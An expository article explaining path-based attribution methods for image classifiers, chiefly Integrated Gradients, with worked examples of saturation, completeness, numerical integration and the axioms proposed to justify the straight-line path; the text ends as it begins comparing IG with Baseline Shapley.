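# Path-based attribution for image classifiers

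## Target image, baseline and path

Path-based attribution methods explain the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Each method uses a target image, whose classification needs explaining, and a baseline. The baseline is a reference image meant to lack the evidence for that classification, such as a plain black picture or a heavily blurred copy of the target. The method moves between the two images in small steps, records how the classifier's output behaves along the way, and condenses the record into an attribution map with one number per pixel or region. Depending on the method, the number is the share of that pixel or region in the output or a measure of its importance. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on something incidental, such as the grass around a cow.

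### The image and the class score

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) represent a colour image as a function from pixel coordinates to three values, in practice the amounts of red, green and blue. Their 224 × 224 images contain 50,176 pixels, and therefore 150,528 numbers. Below, x is the whole array for the target image and xᵢ is a single number in it.

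A neural network uses this array to compute a logit for each class, a raw number that can take any value. A final operation, softmax, then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and most users read them as probabilities. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes this normalised list as the usual form of a classifier's output. The class score, f(x), is the output for the explained class only, which is usually the class that the classifier predicts.

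Whether f is a logit or a probability can change which pixels matter to an explanation. For example, if a classifier gives the logits 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for fox, softmax gives dog a probability of 0.87. Altering pixels in a way that only lowers the cat logit, from 3 to 1, raises the dog probability to 0.96 but leaves the dog logit at 5. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a general version of this for Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from one of the network's internal layers. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the explained class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes.

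Researchers do not agree on which output to explain. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes two positions. One treats the logits as the real output and the probabilities as a convenient way to display them. The other treats the probabilities as the real output and the logits as an intermediate step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) let f range from 0 to 1 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the best-known path method, Integrated Gradients (IG). Sarpong and Commey (2026) take f to be a logit in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The choice also affects test results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which measures among other things how much of a planted trigger a map recovers, found that methods that integrate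 along a path tend to do better on logits, while methods related to Grad-CAM tend to do better on probabilities. A comparison of two methods is therefore hard to interpret if it does not specify f.

### The gradient, and where it goes flat

The gradient of the class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which f changes as that number changes and all the others stay fixed. If the slope for one pixel's red value is 0.4, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.004. A single backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 slopes, so the gradient takes very little compute.

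The gradient was one of the earliest ways to make an attribution map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient therefore affects the score a lot. Textbooks still begin with this method. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, defines a saliency map this way and adds that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

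Noise is the lesser problem. The gradient describes tiny changes to an image in which all the evidence is already present, whereas someone who wants an explanation usually wants to know what the evidence contributed, and that is a large change. Sundararajan and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a network that has a single input number:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. So for x between 0 and 1, the formula f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) reduces to f(x) = x, with slope 1. Above 1, the ReLU term is 0, so f stays at 1 and the slope is 0. Suppose the target is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0. The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the target, and x is the only input that could have raised it. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient map would leave x blank.

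This is called saturation. The class score hardly changes around the target image, so its gradient there is near zero even though the evidence matters. Saturation occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) faded a baseline into a photograph and plotted the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The output for the correct class rose early in the fade, then flattened and was barely changing by the end. This makes sense for a good classifier, since it should still recognize a goldfinch in a slightly dimmer photograph.

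Probabilities make the problem worse, because softmax also has a flat region. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The probability can therefore be about 250 times less responsive for a confident classifier than for an undecided one, even if the logit is rising at the same rate.

### Why a path, and not one big step

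One remedy is to replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value and measure how far the score falls. This works in the one-input example, where the score drops from 1 to 0, but fails when two pixels carry the same evidence. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs at 1 in the target and at 0 in the baseline. The gradient at the target is 0 for both inputs, and setting either input to 0 alone leaves the score at 1, so both methods give each input an attribution of 0. The score falls only when both inputs decrease together. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, such as a dog's two ears, which is a good reason to study how the score changes as the whole image moves towards the baseline.

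The baseline, written x′, is the image at the other end of the path from the target. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they propose a black image, for which the class score is near zero. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, call for a baseline that shows none of what causes the target's classification, and one of the baselines they use is a blurred copy of the target. Results depend on how well the baseline represents "nothing there", which is a difficult question for any single image.

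A path is a continuous sequence of images that joins the baseline and the target image, indexed by a number α from 0 to 1. The simplest is the straight-line path, where the image at α is x′ + α(x − x′) and every pixel fades from baseline to target at the same rate. IG uses this path. If a pixel is black in the baseline (0) and has brightness 0.8 in the target, it has brightness 0.2 at α = 0.25 and 0.4 at α = 0.5. Many other paths between the same two images are possible. One could bring in the left half of the picture before the right, or coarse shapes before fine detail, and the classifier's outputs along the way would differ. Papers on removing image content usually number the path in the opposite direction, with 0 at the target image and 1 at the baseline.

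*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the plain gradient map as the gradient at the end of the path (α = 1), where the score is most likely to be flat.

### The four choices

A path-based attribution depends on more than its path. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one prediction to determine them. A 224 × 224 photograph gives 150,528 unknowns and one equation, so something other than the prediction has to select an answer. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report the assumptions with the map. For path-based methods, the assumptions are four choices: the baseline, the intermediate images, the quantity recorded at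 each of them, and how that record is reduced to a map.

The baseline defines what counts as missing. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the target never changes along the straight line, so IG gives it zero attribution, even if it belongs to a black dog.

The classifier has to process the intermediate images along the path. A half-faded photograph is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training images, and the classifier's output on it may have little to do with how it treats real photographs. Sagemüller and Verdier compare a person half-blended into a hallway to a ghost, which a human viewer would not report as a person present at 50%.

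The quantity recorded can be the gradient, the change in score from one image to the next, or the score itself. The one-input network from above shows the difference. Walk from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5, and take the gradient and the score at the midpoint of each step:

| Step | Gradient × step length | Change in score | Score at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
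| 0.5 to 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole path | sum 1 | sum 1 | average 0.75 |

The gradients and the changes in score both add up to 1, the full rise in the score, so the input now gets the credit it did not get from the gradient at x = 2. IG accumulates gradients because, with many pixels, the gradient has a separate entry for each pixel, while the change in score between two images is a single number for all the pixels that changed. The average of the scores instead measures how well the classification holds up along the path. An average near 1 would mean that the classification holds almost until the baseline.

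The way attributions are reduced to a map can create or erase findings. Suppose the three colour values of a pixel receive the attributions +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Summing them gives the pixel a value of 0, so it does not show on the map. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did with gradients, gives it 0.3. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums over the colours, drops the sign and caps the values at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not obscure the rest. Dropping the sign can hide a finding, however. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, the rims of lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would not have shown this difference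 in sign.

These choices reflect two different questions. IG and its variants measure how the change in score is divided among the pixels, giving shares that add up to f(x) − f(x′). Methods based on masks (arrays that specify how far each pixel has given way to the baseline) test which pixels can be removed before the classification fails. They produce an order of removal, or the smallest part of the image that still suffices for the classification. Sagemüller and Verdier search for such an order directly, by looking for the path of growing masks that keeps the class score high for as long as possible. In the two-input example, the straight line gives each input a definite share of 0.5, but the classifier's behaviour doesn't determine which input to rank higher in a removal order, because either can be removed first without loss and the classification fails only when the second is removed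 too. Sagemüller and Verdier report that in real images with plentiful evidence, it is likewise almost indeterminate which features to preserve longest. A map of shares and a map from a removal order can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### Three tests in brief

Most comparisons between methods rely on a few tests. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two of these, the deletion and insertion curves, in their present form. A deletion curve plots the class score as the tester removes pixels from the target image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and a small area under the curve counts as good. An insertion curve plots the score as the tester restores pixels in the same order, typically onto a blurred copy, and a large area counts as good. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which scores a hit if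 the map's maximum falls on the labelled object and a miss otherwise.

On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for RISE, their own method, which tests a classifier on randomly masked copies of the image. Grad-CAM got 0.123 and 0.677, so papers can claim progress over small differences. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object and included a dummy competitor that always points at the centre of the picture. The dummy was right 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007, where large central objects are common, and 27.7% of the time on the more crowded scenes of COCO. A method that scores 75% on PASCAL VOC 2007 therefore beats the dummy by only 5.5 percentage points.

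## Attribution as a sum of gradients along a path

In the one-input example, the gradients collected between baseline and target added up to the full rise in the score. The same holds for any pair of images, any path between them and nearly any network, because the total change in a quantity equals the integral of its rate of change (the fundamental theorem of calculus).

### From a change in score to a share per pixel

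Write γ(α) for the image at position α on the path, so that γ(0) is the baseline x′ and γ(1) is the target x. Along the path, the class score depends only on α, and the theorem gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ d/dα f(γ(α)) dα

This accounts for the total, but no pixel appears in it yet. The chain rule brings the pixels in. Over a tiny stretch of the path, every number in the image moves a little, and the score changes by the slope of each number times its movement, summed over all the numbers. Take an image with two pixels, whose slopes are 0.4 and −0.2, and a step that raises the first pixel by 0.01 and the second by 0.03. The score changes by 0.4 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.03 = −0.002. This sum, the dot product of gradient and movement, already consists of one part per pixel: +0.004 for the first and −0.006 for the second. A path method keeps the parts separate and accumulates each of them from baseline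 to target:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) is the slope of f with respect to number i at the image γ(α), and γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which that number changes at that point on the path. Each choice of γ gives a different attribution method. Some methods use curved paths, such as one that gradually sharpens a blurred image or one whose direction depends on the classifier's gradients.

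IG is the straight-line case. On the line γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), number i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, which can move outside the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attribution of a pixel value is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient of the model's output with respect to that value along the path. The gradient is averaged because the integral runs from 0 to 1.

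Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). The proof takes two lines, the first using the chain rule and the second the fundamental theorem:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα = ∫₀¹ d/dα f(γ(α)) dα

= f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = f(x) − f(x′)

Nothing in the proof requires the path to be straight.

The path integral requires gradients, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at creases. Crossing a crease at a single point doesn't affect the integral, so Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, require only that the gradient exist almost everywhere along the path. A path that runs along a crease can fail this condition. For example, f = max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivative with respect to either input anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ = x₂ along the whole line.

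In the saturation example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½, so IG = 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

### Computing the integral in steps

Nobody can write down this integral for an ordinary image classifier, so software replaces the average slope with an average over m sample points. A left-end sum cuts the path into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the start of each. With five steps in the saturation example, the sample points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. With fifty steps, 25 of the points lie below 1, and the estimate is 25 × 0.04 = 1.0. Sundararajan and colleagues use right-end points instead, which in this example err on the low side:

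| Sample points | Left-end sum | Right-end sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 51 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

(The table counts the slope at the corner as 0, as common software does.) The perfect score at fifty left-end points is partly luck, because the corner at x = 1 falls exactly on a sample point. Using 51 points brings back a 2% error. In the top row, using a single right-end point means multiplying the gradient at the target by the distance. For a black baseline, this is the older "gradient × input" method, which Sarpong and Commey describe as IG with one step. It gives zero in the same flat region as the plain gradient.

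Completeness provides a check on the computed attributions. The true attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two runs of the classifier to compute, so any gap between the computed sum and this difference is numerical error. With five steps and the gradient taken at the left end of each, the sum is 1.2 although the score rises by 1, a 20% gap. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the attribution in this example as 2, which completeness rules out because the score rises by only 1.

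Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the two totals and take more steps if they disagree. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared maps made with fewer steps against a 300-step reference for AlexNet on ImageNet, and chose 128 steps. Recent work outside images sometimes uses many more. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains language models by comparing a prompt with 128 reference inputs, used 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five, or 73,216 gradient evaluations in all. Singhi and Kumari (2024) complain in *Strengthening Interpretability* that most earlier work overlooked the number of steps and left the choice vague.

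The low end of the 20-to-300 range looks too small for at least one common network. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap between the two totals, as a fraction of the true change in score, for InceptionV3 on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The gap was 71% with 16 equally spaced points and 6.6% with 128, still outside the 5% tolerance. Each doubling of the points cut the gap by roughly half or slightly more. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a similar rate for a variant of IG on synthetic data. Theory predicts this rate for a simple sum of this kind. Halving the gap therefore takes about twice the computation, since every point needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

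### Spending the points where the gradient changes

Equal spacing wastes steps if the gradient is steady over most of the path. A left-end sum holds the slope constant within each step. If the slope is changing at rate r, a step of length h contributes an error of about ½ × |r| × h². Steps should therefore be short where the gradient changes quickly and can be long elsewhere.

RiemannOpt, Swain and Singhi's method, applies this rule once per network. It runs 200 photographs through the classifier with 128 points each, averages how fast the gradients change at each position on the path, and picks the set of positions that minimises the summed error bound. The same positions then serve for every other image. For IG with InceptionV3, the gradients change fastest near α = 0.1, where the photograph is still very dark but has just become recognisable. Swain and Singhi connect this to the random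 brightness changes used in training the network, which taught it to cope with dark pictures. Their results for plain IG are:

| Sample points | Gap with equal spacing | Gap with RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

RiemannOpt improves on equal spacing when there are few points, but the benefit is gone by 128 points. Swain and Singhi claim that it reduces the number of points needed by up to a factor of four, and their figures support this for a variant that sharpens a blurred image. For plain IG, RiemannOpt with 16 points does slightly worse than equal spacing with 32, so the reduction is a little under a factor of two, and a 40% gap remains at 16 points.

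Other evidence on better spacing is mixed. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reached every completeness tolerance it tested in fewer steps than equal spacing. Walker and colleagues first scan the path to see where the logit grows, then place their points there. They found that this helped their own method a great deal but ordinary IG only slightly. If there is enough compute for a few hundred equally spaced points, better spacing probably adds little.

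If a network consists only of piecewise linear operations, an algorithm called ExactLine can compute the integral exactly. However, according to Swain and Singhi, it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models, and it cannot handle the attention and normalisation layers in many current classifiers. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead build classifiers for graphs (data made of nodes and links) using only polynomial operations, which rules out ReLUs. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule that sets both the positions and the weights of its sample points, integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. A network with three of their blocks has gradients of degree at most 7 along the line, so four points suffice. The guarantee covers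 logits but not probabilities, because softmax isn't a polynomial, and it doesn't carry over to an existing photo classifier that uses ReLUs.

All of these schemes weight each gradient by the length of path it represents, so they estimate the same integral. Giving some parts of the path extra weight changes the integral, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that this generally breaks completeness. In the saturation example, doubling the weight of the first half of the path would give x an attribution of 2.

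The completeness check can also miss numerical errors. Swain and Singhi point out that errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. For f = x₁² − x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 1), the correct attributions are +1 and −1. Five left-end points give +0.8 and −0.8. Both are wrong by 20%, but their sum is 0, which matches the change in score. A user who needs accurate values for individual pixels should also compare the map with one computed from twice as many points.

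### One change in score, three divisions

Taking more steps reduces the numerical error, but the attributions still depend on the path, as a product of two inputs shows. Let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 1). The score rises from 0 to 1 and is nonzero only when both inputs are, much as a bicycle detector might require both a frame and wheels. The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁.

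On the straight line, both inputs equal α, so both slopes equal α too. Each input increases by 1 with an average slope of ½, so its attribution is ½.

The path can also raise x₁ first, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then raise x₂. While x₁ moves, x₂ is 0, so the slope for x₁ is 0 and x₁ gets no attribution. While x₂ moves, x₁ is 1, so the slope for x₂ is 1 and the whole change is attributed to x₂. Raising x₂ first reverses the two attributions.

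| Path | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together (IG) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three are complete and describe the same function correctly. The last input to change along the path gets the credit when the evidence has to be combined, and the first gets it when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier two-input ReLU example, where the evidence is redundant, raising x₁ first gives it all the credit and x₂ none. A path that restores the left half of a photograph before the right would therefore give the credit to the right half if the classifier needs both halves, and to the left half if either is enough. Sarpong and Commey do not consider such disagreements errors, since the endpoints fix only the total.

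### Reading a signed value

A positive IG value means that moving the pixel from its baseline value to its target value raised the score, on balance, along the straight line, and a negative value means that the move lowered it. Values are in the units of f. If the logit for "dog" is 2 at the baseline and 12 at the target, the attributions sum to 10, and a pixel with an attribution of 0.5 accounts for a twentieth of the rise. One can read the attributions as parts of the score itself only when the baseline's score is close to zero, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such a baseline. They read attributions this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

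The sign of a pixel's attribution depends on whether the pixel brightens or darkens from the baseline to the image, so the sign alone doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the classifier's output. Consider a pixel of brightness 0.2 in a classifier that is linear in that pixel, with a constant slope of −0.5. Against a black baseline, the pixel brightens by 0.2, so its attribution is 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1. If the image and classifier stay the same but the baseline is white, the pixel darkens by 0.8 and its attribution is −0.8 × −0.5 = +0.4.

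The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) also makes an IG map differ from a sensitivity map. Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.9 and an average slope of 0.1, while another has brightness 0.05 and an average slope of 1. With a black baseline, their attributions are 0.09 and 0.05. The output is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel, but the first accounts for more of the change because its brightness changed much more. The gradient is the better choice for finding pixels where a small edit would change the output most, since IG instead divides the total change in output between the baseline and the image among the pixels.

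A value near zero is the hardest to interpret, because the pixel may equal its baseline value, the classifier may ignore it, or positive and negative effects may cancel. Effects can cancel along the path. With f = 4x(1 − x), for example, the score rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so IG assigns x a value of zero. Effects can also cancel inside the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits each IG value into one part for every route a signal can take from an input through the neurons to the output. The paper applies the same method to a neuron in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3", because large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 downstream routes nearly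 cancelled. These contributions were similar in size to those in cases where the neuron's net effect was large. A blank spot on an IG map is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores that spot.

### What completeness cannot certify

A map can pass the completeness check and still be useless. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 of them. A method would be complete if it assigned the entire difference f(x) − f(x′) to the top-left pixel of every picture, or if it divided the difference equally among all the pixels, even though neither way of distributing it depends on what the picture shows.

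Requiring a path integral doesn't remove the problem, because a path may double back. For f = x₁x₂, a path could begin with a circuit that raises x₁ from 0 to 1, raises x₂ from 0 to 1, lowers x₁ to 0, and then lowers x₂ to 0. The score returns to 0, but x₂'s attribution rises by 1 when x₂ is raised, because x₁ is then 1, and x₁'s attribution falls by 1 when x₁ is lowered, because x₂ is then 1. If the path then follows the straight line to (1, 1), the attributions are −½ for x₁ and 1½ for x₂. With ten circuits they are −9½ and 10½, which still sum to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such paths satisfy completeness and can give negative credit to an input that never lowers the score, which undermined an earlier claim about which methods satisfy the desired rules.

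Completeness determines each attribution when the target and baseline differ in only one input value. IG gives zero to every value that doesn't change, so the one that does must receive the whole difference in the model's output. This is why the completeness check could rule out an attribution of 2 in the saturation example. A photograph and a black baseline differ in almost every value, so the check can only test whether the attributions add up to the right total.

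Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the score's numeric value, as in setting an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label. They justify the straight-line path by further requiring that inputs with the same role in the function and the same values receive the same attribution. Of the three divisions in the table for x₁x₂, only ½ and ½ meets this requirement.

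## Which rules single out the straight line

Symmetry determines how x₁x₂ is divided, but it is only one of the rules, usually called axioms, used to argue for IG. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because every test they could think of confused the faults of a bad attribution method with those of a misbehaving classifier or unnatural test images. Axioms avoid this problem because a method either satisfies them or doesn't, whatever the classifier. They also hoped that only one method would satisfy a short list of axioms. Their proof of this had a gap, which later proofs close by relying on axioms that are less obviously right for photographs.

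### Five axioms and how to break them

Sensitivity has two parts. The first, Sensitivity(a), requires that if the target and the baseline differ in a single input and have different scores, that input receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this rule in the saturation example, where changing x alone raises the score from 0 to 1 but x receives zero attribution.

Sensitivity(b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires zero attribution for any input that does not affect the function's output. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 1). A method that divides the change in score equally among the inputs assigns x₂ an attribution of ½, although x₂ has no effect on f.

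Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently engineers have built them. Consider

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 0 when x₁ is below 1 and follow the same formula otherwise. With baseline (0, 0) and target (3, 1), the score rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, a method that passes the score back through the network unit by unit, replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its total change in output to its total change in input between baseline and target. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer ratio is 1 and the ratio for ReLU(x₁ − 1) is ⅔, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Sundararajan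 and colleagues object to this difference because training could end at either set of weights by chance.

Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Taking the absolute values of an attribution map breaks this. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, the functions x and −x have IG attributions of 1 and −1. These add up to 0, which is correct because the sum of the two functions is always 0. With absolute values, the attributions add up to 2.

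Symmetry preservation, the rule used earlier for x₁x₂, requires two inputs to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the target and equal values in the baseline. The path that raises x₁ before x₂ breaks this rule because it gives the two inputs unequal attributions.

### The 2017 argument

With completeness added to the list, the argument runs as follows.

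1. An attribution method should satisfy sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance. Gradients, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation break sensitivity(a). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break implementation invariance.
2. It should also satisfy sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness.
3. Only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness together.
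4. Among path methods, only IG preserves symmetry.

Step 3 comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, a function gives the total cost of meeting their demands, and a method divides that cost among them. The method Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 is IG with a baseline of zero demand. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths, meaning paths on which no demand reverses direction. Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem instead of giving a proof, arguing that attribution is cost sharing with the baseline at zero.

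They proved step 4 themselves. If a path is not straight, one input moves ahead of another for part of it. One can then build a function that is symmetric in the two inputs and changes only during that part, in proportion to the product of how far each has moved. The lagging input gets more credit, which violates symmetry.

Friedman's theorem covers averages over many paths as well as single paths, and some averages also preserve symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this but set aside the best-known average, mainly because of the computation it requires. That average is taken over all the orders in which inputs can switch one at a time from baseline to target. An image with 10,000 inputs has 10,000! orders, and each takes 10,000 runs of the network.

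### Why the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over

Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost is zero when demand is zero, varies smoothly, and never falls when a demand rises. It also assumes that nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that classifiers don't meet these conditions. A class score can fall as a pixel brightens, so some attributions have to be negative. Once negative values are allowed, the theorem no longer rules out paths that double back, such as the circuits for x₁x₂ above.

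Their counterexample uses f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The score rises from 0 to 1 on the middle leg, where only x₁ changes, and falls back to 0 on the last leg, where only x₂ changes, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets −1. This method satisfies all the axioms in step 3, but no average over monotone paths can match it, because x₂ stays at 0 on any monotone path and both attributions are then 0.

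The same path shows that completeness does not always imply sensitivity(a), contrary to the 2017 paper. For f = x₁(1 − x₂), the score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the target, and only x₁ differs between them. On this path the score changes only during the last leg, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1 and x₁ gets 0. The implication does hold for IG and other monotone path methods.

An extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes the problem. It requires that no input get a negative attribution if the score never falls along any monotone path from baseline to target. In the counterexample, x₁x₂ never falls along such a path, so the −1 violates this axiom. With it added, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof adds a steep linear function to the class score to make the total non-decreasing,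 applies Friedman's theorem to the total, and uses linearity to remove the added part. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max layers, provided that the paths don't run along the boundaries where the network isn't differentiable. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths if the paths are allowed to double back.

Step 4 also has a gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas described in 2021. The symmetry rule applies only to inputs with equal baseline values and equal target values. A method could therefore take the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but raise x₁ first on the way to (1, 2) without breaking the rule.

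### Axioms that do lead to IG

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when an input's unit or zero point changes and the classifier is adjusted to match. For example, a temperature reading should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. A path method that satisfies the axiom has to use the same shape of path for every pair of images, stretched to fit each pair, so it can no longer go straight to (1, 1) but take a detour to (1, 2).

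They prove four routes to IG:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity |
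| All methods that use a baseline, for very smooth functions | A fixed division of products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with target (1, 3), the score rises from 0 to 1, so the shares must be ¼ and ¾, which are the shares IG gives. The rule makes good sense for investors who pool their money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it suits cost sharing better than machine learning.

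Symmetric monotonicity applies when, everywhere between the baseline and the target, one score responds no more steeply to input i than another score does to input j. It requires that the attribution of i, divided by how far i moved, be no greater than the same ratio for j. In the example with target (1, 3), the slopes for the two inputs are always equal, so the ratios must be equal too, which again gives ¼ and ¾. For ReLU networks, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of the axiom that doesn't rely on derivatives.

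The fixed division in the last row splits a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ receives 100/101 of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Continuity extends the rule to any function that polynomials approximate well enough. This characterisation is mathematically tidy but not a very persuasive argument for IG, because someone who doubts IG will doubt the rule for exponents for the same reason.

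### IG and Baseline Shapley on x₁x₂²

The main alternative to the straight line is the average over all input orders, which the 2017 paper set aside. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call it Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. For a given order, the method switches the inputs one at a time from baseline value to target value and credits each input with the change in score that its switch causes. It then averages each input's credit over every possible order.

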